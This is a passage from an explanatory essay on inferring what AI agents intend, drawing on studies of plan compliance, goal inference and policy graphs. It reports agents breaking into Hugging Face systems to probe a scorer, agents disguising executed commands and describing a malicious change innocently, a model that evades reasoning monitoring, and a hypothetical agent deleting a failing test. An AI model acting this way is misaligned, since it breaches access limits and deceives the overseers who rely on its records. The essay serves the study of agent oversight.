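Her approval may also be a poor predictor of whether the plan will work. A language model rated the quality of household plans from two of the models, and its ratings were almost unrelated to success (correlations of at most 0.18). Human reviewers might do better, but Oota and colleagues did not ask people to approve plans.

### Instructions and habits

Sometimes the plan comes from the person who sets up the agent. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent with four models. The standard plan had four phases, which were to find the relevant code, reproduce the error, correct it and test the correction. Liu and colleagues scored each run by combining three fractions:

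Plan compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × absence of extra phases)^(1/3)

Suppose the shop agent finds the code, corrects it and stops. It has covered half the phases, has half in the right order and has added no extra ones, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63. That seems high for an agent that never checked whether its correction worked. A programmer would learn more from seeing the three fractions separately.

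The models often followed habits from their training instead of the plan. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the error on easier problems. Devstral-small reproduced the error before fixing it, even when the instructions put the fix first. Without a plan, both models still followed much of the standard procedure. Recordings of earlier runs could predict what models like these will do better than the instructions could.

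A plan can also affect an agent that doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 complied less with the standard plan than the other models, but its success rate dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3 and raised success rates for all four models. So an agent's next action can depend on how recently it received an instruction, even if the instruction hasn't changed.

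### Inferring goals from actions

If stated plans are unreliable, an observer can try to infer the agent's goals from its actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is harder with a language model than with an animal. Someone watching a dog can usually assume that it wants food and infer from its movements where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

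Suppose the shop agent deletes a test that its fix fails. It may be trying to get a passing result by any means, or it may believe that the test is out of date. Either would explain the deletion. The programmer could show the agent that the test is valid and see whether it still deletes the test, although this might also make the agent more cautious about tests in general.

Methods that infer goals from movement avoid much of this uncertainty by restricting the possibilities. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trains a model to infer what simulated agents want, what they believe and where they are going. The simulation has six kinds of activity and 24 possible destinations, and the agents take nearly the shortest route. The paper acknowledges that strongly irrational routes would break the link between an agent's goal and its movements. By contrast, nobody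 could list every goal that a programming agent might adopt, and such an agent may repeat a failed command many times.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also questions whether the usual assumptions about rational behaviour hold for these agents. It proposes judging their actions against their internal beliefs as well as the facts. For example, searching the wrong folder may look aimless, but it makes sense if the agent believes the file is there.

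### Motives attributed after an incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers examine about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work, rather than to steal answers.

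Part of the evidence came from the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Other AI agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every motive they found in that reasoning. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. At least 86 agents therefore had both of the first two labels, so the labels alone are not enough to tell which motive mattered more. When the GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to choose a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR considers these two motives hard to separate.

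The agents' behaviour supports the same reading. They had already found a way to generate the strings that counted as answers, but they continued, wrongly believing that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to continue. Ward and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes course, but nobody arranged this case as an experiment.

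METR was cautious about its conclusions because its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not have time to check the labels carefully. Many records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers relied on the GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read them. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the summary did not make the deception clear. METR also could not rule out that its AI assistants had misled it.

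The researchers had no access to the models behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. They could read these agents' reasoning but could not change a step and rerun the model to see whether the reasoning had influenced the action.

Records of actions can be false too. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had made at least one command appear as a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious attempts at this but could not rule out subtler ones. To infer intentions from actions, an observer therefore needs records that the agent cannot alter.

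The agents wrote much of this reasoning before they acted, so someone monitoring it at the time could have used it as a warning. Getting such warnings from future models depends on their continuing to reason in ways people can follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model could evade monitoring of its reasoning when told to. According to Gizmodo, the company found a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works compared with earlier models.

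### Whether policy graphs could help

An intention-aware policy graph does not depend on an agent's own account of itself. But its published tests, in simulated kitchens and on city streets, did not involve language-model agents, and Montese (2026) questions how well such explanations would work for them. She points out that developers train language models to predict text rather than to learn what it means, and she thinks this limits how reliably anyone can trace a purpose from a model's input to its output. She also asks whether reliable explanations are always possible for artificial agents.

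Her doubt is more about what "intention" means than about forecasting. If an agent tests its corrections in 90 of 100 similar runs, an observer can expect it to do so again, whatever its developers trained it to predict. The practical difficulty is deciding which runs are similar.

Liu and colleagues' work suggests this is possible for a narrow task. Their software sorted a programming agent's actions into phases, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people on a sample of 320 actions. An observer could use these phases in a discretiser and define a desire to test the correction, which the agent fulfils by running a new test after changing the code.

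Phases alone would leave out most of what the agent has read, including error messages and instructions. Four phases and ten true-or-false predicates give 4,096 possible states. Adding ten more predicates to describe the instructions would give more than four million states, many of which would never appear in the recordings.

Long histories cause another problem because a policy graph assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next action. Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents of their plan changed what they did, even though the task stayed the same. A discretiser would therefore need to record how long ago the agent last received its plan, and perhaps much else from earlier in the run.

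New instructions can also make old recordings misleading. In the Hugging Face incident, agents received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. A graph based on agents working alone would contain no examples of this, and its closest known state could predict poorly what an agent will do when it has just joined a group of hundreds.

Policy graphs would probably work best for agents that repeat similar tasks under stable instructions. The text an agent writes could make the graphs more useful. If the agent states a purpose in its reasoning that nobody had considered, such as finding out how a scorer works, the observer can add it as a desire and test it against the recorded actions.

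The programmer could also include the announced plan in the discretiser. Suppose the shop agent tests its correction in 95 per cent of the runs where its plan mentions testing and in 60 per cent of the runs where it doesn't. The plan then improves the forecast, even though the agent sometimes departs from it. If the figure is 90 per cent in both cases, she can still expect a test, but the plan doesn't improve the forecast.
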